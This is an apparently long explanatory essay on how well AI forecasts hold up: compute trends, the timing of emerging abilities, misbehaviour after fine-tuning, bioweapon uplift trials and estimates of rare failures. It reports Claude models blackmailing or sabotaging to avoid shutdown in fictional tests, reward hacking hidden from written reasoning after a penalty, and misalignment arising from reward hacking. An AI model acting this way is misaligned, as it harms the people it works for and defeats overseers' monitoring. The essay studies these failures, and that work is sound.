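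Even the central estimate weakens the case for a fixed compute cut-off. After three years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with about 5 × 10²³ operations.

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A cut-off at that level would have missed them. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. If analysts overestimate an efficient new model's compute when fitting a trend, they attribute to compute some of the gains that came from better algorithms, and so underestimate how fast algorithms are improving.

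Using a single compute figure across companies and years failed, but compute can still predict well inside one company, where the developer knows the true figure and can hold the method fixed. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Which holdout resembles the next model

All these predictors come with some out-of-sample test, but the tests differ in what they hold out.

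| Held out | Example | What the test cases still share with the fitted ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random models | Ho and colleagues, converting capability to time horizon | Period, developers and training methods |
| Groups of related tasks | Nguyen and Fithian | The same 26 models |
| Developers | The judge study, six models whose developers keep them closed | Period and, probably, training methods |
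| Stronger models | The judge study, by distance above the best older model | Often the same generation of methods |
| Later models | Ho and colleagues, September 2024 cut-off | Nothing from after the cut-off, if the analysts are strict |

A random holdout is the easiest kind of holdout test to pass. Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion formula to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. But the fitted models included some from 2023 and 2025, so the formula only had to interpolate to predict a held-out model from 2024. Capability and horizon have also both risen with time, so they would correlate whether or not one helps to predict the other. A prediction from release date alone would be a fairer baseline for the formula than no information at all.

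The same test shows the danger of small samples. FrontierMath, a single benchmark, explained 97% of the variation in horizons, apparently more than the combined scale did, but it shared only about ten models with METR's data. The median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data to test was 62%.

Holding out a developer tests whether a predictor has learned one company's habits. The judge method beat its baseline on all six closed models, but these came from only three companies and were all trained in a similar way. Holding out the strongest models seems closer to what evaluators need. The judge method also did well on this test, and its errors did not grow as the new models got further ahead of the old ones. But it had failed badly on the first reasoning models because the training method had changed, and a holdout by capability includes such a change only by chance.

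A trend used to predict the next, stronger model should be tested on models released after the ones it was fitted to, with most attention to those that set records. Testing it on a random holdout can greatly understate the forecast error. Suppose horizons doubled every seven months until January 2024 and every four months afterwards. A flexible curve fitted to a random 60% of the models from 2019 to 2025 will predict the other 40% well, but a line fitted only to models released before January 2024 will forecast horizons that are 2.4 times too short after one year and six times too short after two.

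The cut-off has to apply to everything in the test, not just the list of models. An analyst who tests a forecast as of 2024 with benchmarks written in 2025, or with a type of curve that became popular because it fits reasoning models, is using information that wasn't available in 2024. Repeating the test at many cut-offs helps, as in the judge study, where the method failed to beat its baseline in four of ten tests on past half-years in mathematics and science. But half-yearly cut-offs from 2019 to 2026 would give about 14 tests, and perhaps two of them, the most informative about the next change in how developers train models, would span a real change of that kind.

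### The case for drawing the line anyway

Simple extrapolation has a better record than the failures above suggest, because other forecasting methods fail too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock compared specialists' forecasts of political and economic events with crude rules, such as assuming that recent change would continue, and the rules did better. Individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not beat trend extrapolation either, although few of the tournament's questions concerned AI.

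Greenblatt wrote that before GPT-5 came out, he had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. The trend line with a seven-month doubling time predicted 1.6 hours and the one with a four-month doubling time predicted 2.4. GPT-5's measured horizon was 2.3 hours. *AI 2027* also gave detailed reasons to expect faster progress than what followed, while the forecasters in Steinhardt's contests expected too little. Extrapolating a trend line leaves out persuasive arguments in either direction, which avoids the errors that many bad arguments would cause.

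The exponential curve also has only two adjustable numbers, which limits overfitting. METR compared it with linear and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. METR rejected an S-shaped curve that levels off because the data showed no sign of slowing, so tiny changes in the measurements would have greatly shifted the predicted ceiling. This is a sound reason to prefer the simpler curve, but it isn't evidence against a ceiling.

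The defence works best when the quantity has risen smoothly and the forecast looks only a few months ahead. It is weaker for longer-range forecasts, where past misses give some idea of how wide the error range should be. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the forecast for a year later is about 90 hours with a doubling time of seven months and about 270 hours with one of 3.6 months. A forecaster who publishes only the second figure is assuming that the trend in the newest and shortest stretch of data will continue.

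## Experiments that train many models to test a predictor

Researchers who need more cases than developers have released can train their own models. A small model trains quickly on a single graphics card, so one person can train a hundred, changing one thing at a time and observing the outcome in each. Researchers can also prevent some models from acquiring an ability, then count how often a predictor wrongly predicts that they have it. However, the models in these experiments are small or only lightly modified, and the abilities are usually simple.

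### Forecasting when an ability will appear

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studied *induction*, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in a text. If a story has mentioned "Harry Potter" and "Harry" comes up again, induction lets a model predict "Potter". Language models acquire this ability suddenly during training. Induction needs two parts of the model. The *previous-token head* records which word came before each word, and the *induction head* uses these records to find what followed "Harry" last time. Earlier research had shown that the previous-token head forms first, so Howe used its strength as a capability predictor.

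Howe trained 30 small models on an invented language, varying only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, where a step is one update of the model's weights. The alarm went off when the previous-token score reached 0.10. Its timing had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the timing of induction (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995). The median warning came 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training up to induction.

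A rule based on training loss also had a correlation of 0.977, but its median warning was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it came 25 steps late, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight to give it the best chance. Loss drops sharply when induction appears, so this rule mostly detected an event that was already under way. Evaluators of an early warning therefore need to know its lead time as well as its correlation.

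Howe *preregistered* these tests by recording the rule, the measure of success and the pass mark before the data existed, which stops a researcher from adjusting them to suit the results. Howe had registered correlation as the measure for comparing the two rules, and the precursor failed to beat loss on it. Howe reported the failure and added lead time as a measure afterwards. Preregistration could not ensure that correlation was a good measure, but it lets readers see that the measure changed. Howe kept the records in a public repository and not with a third party, so readers have to trust that the repository lists every attempt.

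The registered rule forecast that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The table includes a later test of a revised rule. The table's last column gives the lowest true success rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

| What differed from the models used to build the rule | Forecasts that were correct | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | 15 of 15 | 82% |
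| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| A different invented language | 9 of 10 | 61% |
| A different learning rate (revised rule) | 5 of 5 | 55% |

Howe revised the rule after running tests meant to make it fail. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, made the gap between alarm and induction 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of examples per update made it 2.35 times as long. The original rule had passed its blind tests because the wider model and the new language hardly changed the pace of learning.

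Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to induction. Howe therefore registered a new forecast that induction would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This forecast is much less precise, since for an alarm at step 5,500 the interval runs from 6,105 to 7,480, nearly as wide as the whole spread among the original 30 models. The five new results fell between 1.16 and 1.23, so a narrower interval would also have contained them. But all five models used the same learning rate, so they are close to a single test of whether the rule works at new learning rates.

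### Zero false alarms, then ten out of ten

Howe also trained 18 models that could not learn induction, for example because they had only one layer or their training text contained no repetition. None set off the alarm, so the exact version of the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/18), or about 15%.

Even that bound applies only to more runs of the same kind. In the original language, the next word depended only on the current one, so recording the previous word helped a model only when the text repeated itself. Howe then built a language in which the previous word was useful for another reason. Ten models trained on it could not learn induction, but all ten developed the precursor and set off the alarm.

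Howe had predicted this and registered a stricter alarm, which also required the model to show a slight tendency to copy repeated text. It gave no false alarms in either language, and its median warning in the new one was 1,900 steps. Howe counts 33 blocked models without a false alarm under the stricter version, which lowers the upper bound on the false-alarm rate to about 9%. But there were only about three kinds of blocked model: those without repetition, those with one layer and those trained on the new language. For predicting whether a new kind of training run will cause false alarms, the sample size is therefore about three and the upper bound is 63%.

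### Predictors that failed the same tests

Before turning to language, Howe tested predictors on 466 runs that showed *grokking*, in which a model memorises its training examples and learns the general pattern only much later. Many ideas failed:

- One predictor, which measured patterns in the model's internal activity, gave 34,200 steps of warning in validation. In a preregistered follow-up it gave false alarms, and it turned out to have been detecting mainly Howe's changes to the training.
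- Thresholds fitted to arithmetic tasks did not work on image tasks, or the other way round.
- On one set of arithmetic runs, no predictor could keep its false-alarm rate to 5%, because some models that never learned the pattern showed stronger signs of progress than models that were about to learn it.

Another failure is a clear case of overfitting to a training method. A forecaster that combined several features gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs, with few false alarms. Howe then altered the training so that the overall size of the model's weights no longer tracked its progress. The forecaster's warning time collapsed because the change disrupted the features that had suppressed false alarms. A simpler measure of what the model had learned still gave thousands of steps of warning, although it was more prone to false alarms. Having hundreds of runs did not prevent this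 overfitting, because those used to build the forecaster all shared one training method.

### From induction to dangerous capabilities

Public models give some evidence that the order of events is general. In saved versions of models from three families, the previous-token head always formed before induction. But each model had only one run, and the five Pythia models, which shared the relevant training settings, all acquired induction after about 2.1 billion tokens. The public models therefore could not show whether the alarm explains differences between otherwise identical runs.

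A developer who wanted such an alarm for a dangerous capability would need to know the capability's precursor. Howe did not have to search through hundreds of internal measurements for one that happened to fit, because researchers had already worked out how induction operates. No comparable account exists of how a model guides a beginner through making a pathogen, which probably draws on many kinds of knowledge and skill. The developer would therefore have to search, and would face the same risk of lucky matches as someone choosing among 200 benchmarks.

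To count false alarms, the developer would also need runs in which the capability never appears. Howe suggests removing the training data that the capability depends on, which is possible in principle at any scale. But frontier developers may train only one model of a given kind, and a full-size run made solely for this purpose would be very expensive. If Howe's 84% figure held, a capability due to appear on the last day of a 90-day run would set off the alarm about 14 days earlier, which would be enough time to prepare safeguards or pause the run.

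### Predicting misbehaviour from training data

Researchers can also study larger models without training them from scratch. They *fine-tune* an existing model, which means training it further on a small dataset. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow flaw, such as flattering people who have bad business plans, sometimes makes it misbehave in many other ways. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this from the data before fine-tuning.

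They collected outcomes for 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and resisting shutdown. For each kind of misbehaviour, each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each, both before and after fine-tuning. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless data would cause in the same model. The test set paired the five most capable models with nine datasets that the forecaster had not seen. Misbehaviour increased in 95 of its 426 cases (22%).

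The forecaster uses a language model to rate how strongly the dataset encourages each kind of misbehaviour. A logistic regression then combines four numbers: the rating for the misbehaviour being predicted, the highest rating for any misbehaviour, the base rate of the predicted misbehaviour in earlier fine-tuning runs, and how often the model misbehaved in that way before fine-tuning.

The table compares forecasts by Brier score and by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with an increase gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

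| Forecast | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 22% for every case | 0.500 | 0.173 |
| Base rate for each kind of misbehaviour | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Chen and colleagues' forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 |

About half of the forecaster's improvement over a constant forecast of 22% came from base rates. Seventeen leading language models, asked directly for a forecast, had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.65, so they all ranked cases worse than the base rates did. Three of them reached 0.72 to 0.76 when also given the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same data.

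Base rates give the same forecast for every dataset, so they cannot help a developer choose between them. Among cases with the same kind of misbehaviour, base rates have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while the full forecaster has 0.79. This difference is the best evidence that reading the data helps.

But the 426 cases came from only 27 combinations of model and dataset, and six of the nine datasets were versions of one collection of conversations. If outcomes within a combination have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is about 78. The forecaster and the base rates differed by 0.019 in Brier score. By the earlier formula, reliably detecting that gap would take about 870 independent cases, or about 220 if the difference between the two scores varies half as much from case to case as the formula assumed. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 200 random splits of models and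 datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. The forecaster therefore does better than chance, but a single split can give a misleading estimate of how much better.

Holding out the most capable models was also a weaker test than it sounds, because three of the forecaster's four inputs do not depend on the model being fine-tuned and the fourth had little influence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their forecaster mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. Its success suggests that hazardous data affected the weaker and stronger models in the study similarly, but not that the forecaster can predict when a stronger model will react differently. The held-out models, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, were also less capable than the leading models of 2026.

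The choice of holdout also affected which method looked best. On a validation set of new datasets but only weaker models, flexible machine-learning methods reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression. On the five stronger models, the flexible methods reached 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out one of the twelve weaker models at a time and choosing the method that best predicted the omitted models.

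### When multiple-choice answers and conduct differ

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 ordinary conversations before fine-tuning. This reduced misbehaviour on the multiple-choice questions for all four models. For GPT-4.1, however, deleting the same number of examples at random reduced it more. Without that comparison, readers could have wrongly credited the forecasts with that model's improvement.

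They then had another AI model hold long conversations with the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and rate how concerning their behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The average was 2.91 with filtering and 2.95 without it. There were 1,500 conversations for each version, but they fell into 15 groups by type of misbehaviour. Accounting for this grouping made the confidence intervals 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide, so the 1,500 conversations gave about as much information as 140 to 220 independent ones. The test could not show whether filtering had improved the model's behaviour.

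*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows a larger gap between a test and what it stands for. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The paper's test averaged results from three such scenarios, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials.

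Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on responses that avoided the misbehaviour, which lowered the rate to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasoning lowered it to 3%, and using about three times as much of this data lowered it to 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A developer who used the three scenarios as a risk indicator would have seen the rate fall by more than 90%, although the model was not much safer in general.

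Training on a quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked better. It achieved the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also had the best overall result for misbehaviour on the separate audit. The audit result is more convincing than the test result because the researchers tried many versions of their training data on the three test scenarios, so the winning version's result there may be partly luck.

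The same problem affected a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it on the imitation scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the imitation scenarios. The two models also differed in other ways, so the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence that the choice of training data caused the problem.

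The three scenarios were a fair sample of a wider problem until the model trained on close copies of them. After that, its score on them was effectively in-sample, and only a separate, different kind of audit revealed that the wider problem remained.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Training can also change what a model reveals about its behaviour. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in training through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes it. Models that reason in writing often mention such shortcuts, and developers look for these mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

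Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Hacking-related language in the reasoning fell by 61%. Over the same period, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

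Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%, from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have shown a large improvement even though hacking increased.

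Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which might have increased anyway as training went on. Each condition had only one run, so random differences between runs could account for part of the effect. Training ten small models with the penalty and ten without it would show how much of the effect is due to chance.

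### Repeating the experiments on other models

Results from one company's models do not always hold for another's. Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to hack rewards during training became broadly misaligned, for example sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious people. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce this with public models and tools. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute did this work using two sizes of Olmo-3 and two of GPT-OSS. The models consistently learned to hack rewards, but broad misalignment appeared only on some tests and not reliably across models or runs.

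A predictor that treated reward hacking as a sign of broad misalignment could therefore have worked well on Anthropic's models and given false alarms on these. The reproduction does not refute the original result, because the models and training differed. The researchers also found another way that hacking can be hidden. When they added a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, some models hacked while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty did not target the reasoning, so avoiding Google's mistake would not have prevented this.

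Earlier training can matter as much as the data a forecaster uses. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were meant to behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Chen and colleagues' forecaster would be almost unable to tell such models apart, since the data and base rates would be the same for both.

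Experiments like these can establish causes and measure false-alarm rates much better than comparisons of released models, because researchers can change one thing and repeat the run. A developer could test whether a predictor also works for larger models trained in new ways by preregistering forecasts from its small models before each larger one finishes training. Collecting even ten outcomes this way would take years.

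## Dangerous-capability proxies checked against human trials and deployed systems

Howe could let small models learn induction and record when it happened. Nobody can do the same for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, because the outcome would be an attack. Real attacks are too rare to provide enough data, so evaluators measure dangerous capabilities by *proxy*, meaning they measure something safe and common instead.

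Dangerous-capability proxies usually involve several substitutions. A benchmark score stands in for how much a model helps people, a safe task stands in for a harmful one, and a few thousand test queries stand in for billions of real ones. Human trials can check the first substitution, and records from deployed models can partly check the third. The second is the hardest to check because nobody can run the harmful task for comparison.

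### Nine ratios for one regression

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the result as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio of 2 means the model doubled performance, and a ratio below 1 means people did worse with it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because a model can make people do worse.

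Trials take months, and developers release new models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose to predict the ratio for a new model from its benchmark scores:

Predicted U = constant + b₁ × score₁ + b₂ × score₂ + …

Analysts would fit the weights b to past trials. Developers would then run a new trial only as a spot check, or when the predicted ratio passed a threshold.

Dangerous-capability proxies are difficult to check against human trials because there have been few trials. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using models on harmful tasks, and only five report ratios.

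| Trial | Task | People per arm | Uplift ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Planning a biological attack | 4 to 6 teams | 0.94 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research questions on biological threats | 25 | 1.15 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, 2025 | Planning how to acquire a biological weapon | Not given | 2.1 (significant) |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 system card, 2025 | The same | Not given | Opus 4: 2.5 (significant); Sonnet 4: 1.7; Sonnet 3.7: 1.5 |
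| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 system card, 2025 | Reconstructing a virus | Not given | Opus 4.5: 1.97; Opus 4: 1.82; Sonnet 3.7: 1.32 |

A regression with eight benchmarks and a constant would fit these nine ratios perfectly, whatever the benchmarks measured. Four benchmarks unrelated to the ratios would account for half the variation on average. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases per weight, so nine ratios are one too few to fit even a single weight.

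The nine ratios also aren't fully independent. Seven come from one company, and models in the same trial probably share a control group. If ratios from the same trial correlate at 0.5, the nine carry about as much information as five independent ones. With five cases, even a single benchmark chosen in advance must have a correlation of at least 0.88 with uplift to pass a 5% significance test.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears three times. On the same kind of planning task, its ratio is 2.1 in one system card and 1.5 in another. Its benchmark scores did not change, so no regression on those scores could explain the difference. Noise or a change in the trial moved the ratio by more than half the gap between the best and worst models in the second card.

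The other four evaluations found no significant effect and gave no ratio. An analyst who fitted the regression only to published ratios would leave out mostly disappointing results and so overestimate how much models help.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want evidence that safe tasks can stand in for harmful ones. They suggest measuring uplift on many pairs of safe and harmful tasks and accepting a type of proxy if the two uplifts correlate at 0.25 or more. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only 6% of the variation, and researchers would need about 120 independent pairs to detect it reliably. Even with that many pairs, the test could not include the most harmful tasks.

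### What small arms can detect

With n people in each arm, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. OpenAI's 2024 study, with 25 people per arm, could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for research on people. Its ratio of 1.15 was not significant, but the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also scored answers on five criteria, including accuracy, completeness and time. If a model has no effect and the criteria are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five will appear significant at the 5% level. Correcting for this makes a real effect even harder to detect.

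Anthropic's earlier trials were smaller. Two of those without a published ratio had eight and ten people per arm, enough to detect differences of about 1.4 and 1.25 standard deviations. Significant results from trials this small tend to be overestimates. In the planning trials, the two significant ratios are also the two highest. These results still contributed to the stricter safety level that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

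In both of Anthropic's three-model comparisons, the stronger and newer models gave more help, as benchmarks would suggest. But three models would fall into the expected order by chance one time in six, and the two comparisons share two models, so they are not independent. The ratio also rose from about 1 in the RAND and OpenAI studies to about 2 in Anthropic's, which fits the improvement in benchmark scores, although the tasks and scoring changed too.

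### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much better trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used a model.

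The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

These results were quite different from what benchmarks had suggested. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on a virology troubleshooting test. Zhang and colleagues note that a leading model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on that test. But the test's questions came from experts, who know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. In one laboratory task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices who used them requested the right ones no more often than novices who did not. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On the one task with enough successes to check, people who used the models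 more did no better.

The trial's interval excludes a fivefold improvement from model help but not a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. To reliably detect a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people per arm.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, and planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. The trial clearly refutes these forecasts of how many novices would finish, but it is consistent with the forecasters' view of how much models help, because their implied ratio of 2.25 lies inside the trial's interval.

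Low success rates cause another problem for the uplift ratio, which becomes infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds and someone with a model does. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model gives people an entirely new capability and deserves the highest scrutiny. But if everyone in a trial of this size had a 2% chance of success, with or without a model, the ratio would be infinite 17% of the time.

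### Twenty-one steps out of 22

The trial's other outcomes look better for the models. More people succeeded at growing cells with models than without them (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059), and the gap was wider among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (p = 0.025). Both tests were one-sided, so they counted only an improvement as evidence. Growing cells was also one of four individual tasks that Hong and colleagues tested in two sets of participants. Correcting for the four tasks alone would lower the 5% threshold to 0.0125, which neither result meets.

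Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher among people with models than among those without. If the steps were independent and the models useless, a result at least this good would happen about once in 180,000 trials. But nobody can reach a late step without passing the early ones, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. If the steps within each task were completely dependent, the result would amount to the group with models doing better on all four tasks, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The same people attempted all four tasks, which weakens the evidence further.

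Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they fitted after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that they help at all. The most likely reading is therefore that AI models help modestly. This result applies to novices using mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case.

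This expensive trial would add only one case to Vaccaro and colleagues' regression. Participants could switch freely between models from three companies, so the result cannot be matched to any one model's benchmark scores.

### The same models on a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology problems solvable at a desk. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts, who had worked without models, on three of them. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

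The models came from the same companies and mostly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, yet the effect was much larger. The lower end of this interval, 2.63, is just above the upper end of the interval for Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, 2.62. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

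That is plausible, but the computer study is a weaker check on benchmarks than it appears, because its tasks were benchmark problems. If a model can answer a question alone, a novice only has to pass the answer on. Some novices failed to do this, since models working alone often beat novices who were using them. Benchmark scores and uplift therefore agree partly because of the study's design, whereas in the laboratory someone still had to do the work by hand.

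The number of people was also small. Ten participants without a scientific background answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Comparing each person with themselves removes the effect of differences in ability between people, but ten is still a small sample of novices, however many questions they answer. Another 47 people with programming experience typically did one long task each.

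### Expert-level plans without uplift

Amazon ran a larger trial on planning, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 527 people with a little relevant education to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In each of the four domains, one group planned with an unreleased model, a second planned without it, and a third planned without it and then used it to revise the plan. Each group had 35 to 49 people. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

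Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the model improved both new and revised plans by at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure. Both improvements also had to be significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Only the radiological domain met both conditions. Amazon then added safeguards, and a repeat of the test no longer found material uplift.

In all four domains, however, experts rated at least 19% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level or better, above the study's 10% threshold for that measure. An evaluator who used that threshold as an alarm would have raised four alarms, only one of them correct by the study's main criterion.

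The strict rule may also have missed real effects. If a domain had 25 comparisons, the correction would lower the significance threshold from 5% to 0.2%. With 45 people using the model and 90 working without it, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect would rise from about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations. Requiring two significant results makes misses even more likely. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the two are independent, both will detect it only 64% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues consider strict corrections a mistake in safety research because a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. They recommend that researchers publish both corrected and uncorrected results so that readers can apply their own standard.

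Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success remain untested. Gupta and colleagues regard this as unavoidable. Their trial measures whether a model makes plans look better to experts. That is closer to the harm than a benchmark score is, but it is still a proxy.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Misbehaviour by the model itself is easier to observe, because developers can examine what their models do in use. But small tests can't rule out rare failures. If a model gives 1,000 harmless answers in testing, the rule of three excludes only failure rates above about 0.3%, and a rate just below that could still produce millions of failures in a billion conversations.

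Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring how close it came to causing a failure. Their method has four steps:

1. For each query, estimate the probability p that one answer will show the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
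4. Extend the line to a larger n and convert the score back, using p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow a predictable pattern even when the rest do not.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln p, where p is that chance, falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On a straight line, −ln p falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a chance of about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

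Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and predicted the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below 0.02.

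A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. In this case, using only ten points worked better than using all of them, because the ordinary queries contained little information about the extremes. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that using ten points makes the line sensitive to which queries are in the test.

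Jones and colleagues' larger query sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the small ones, and both came from the same automatic generator. This test was a random holdout, the easiest kind to pass. Real users ask different things than test writers do, and attackers change their approach when it fails. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they did not test that or any shift in the kind of query.

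### Predicted and observed misbehaviour

OpenAI has compared forecasts with how its models behaved after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the earlier model's last answer, and had the new model answer instead. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

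Across three releases, the 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. A fairer comparison is with a forecast that rates will stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, about what chance would give, and its average score was no better.

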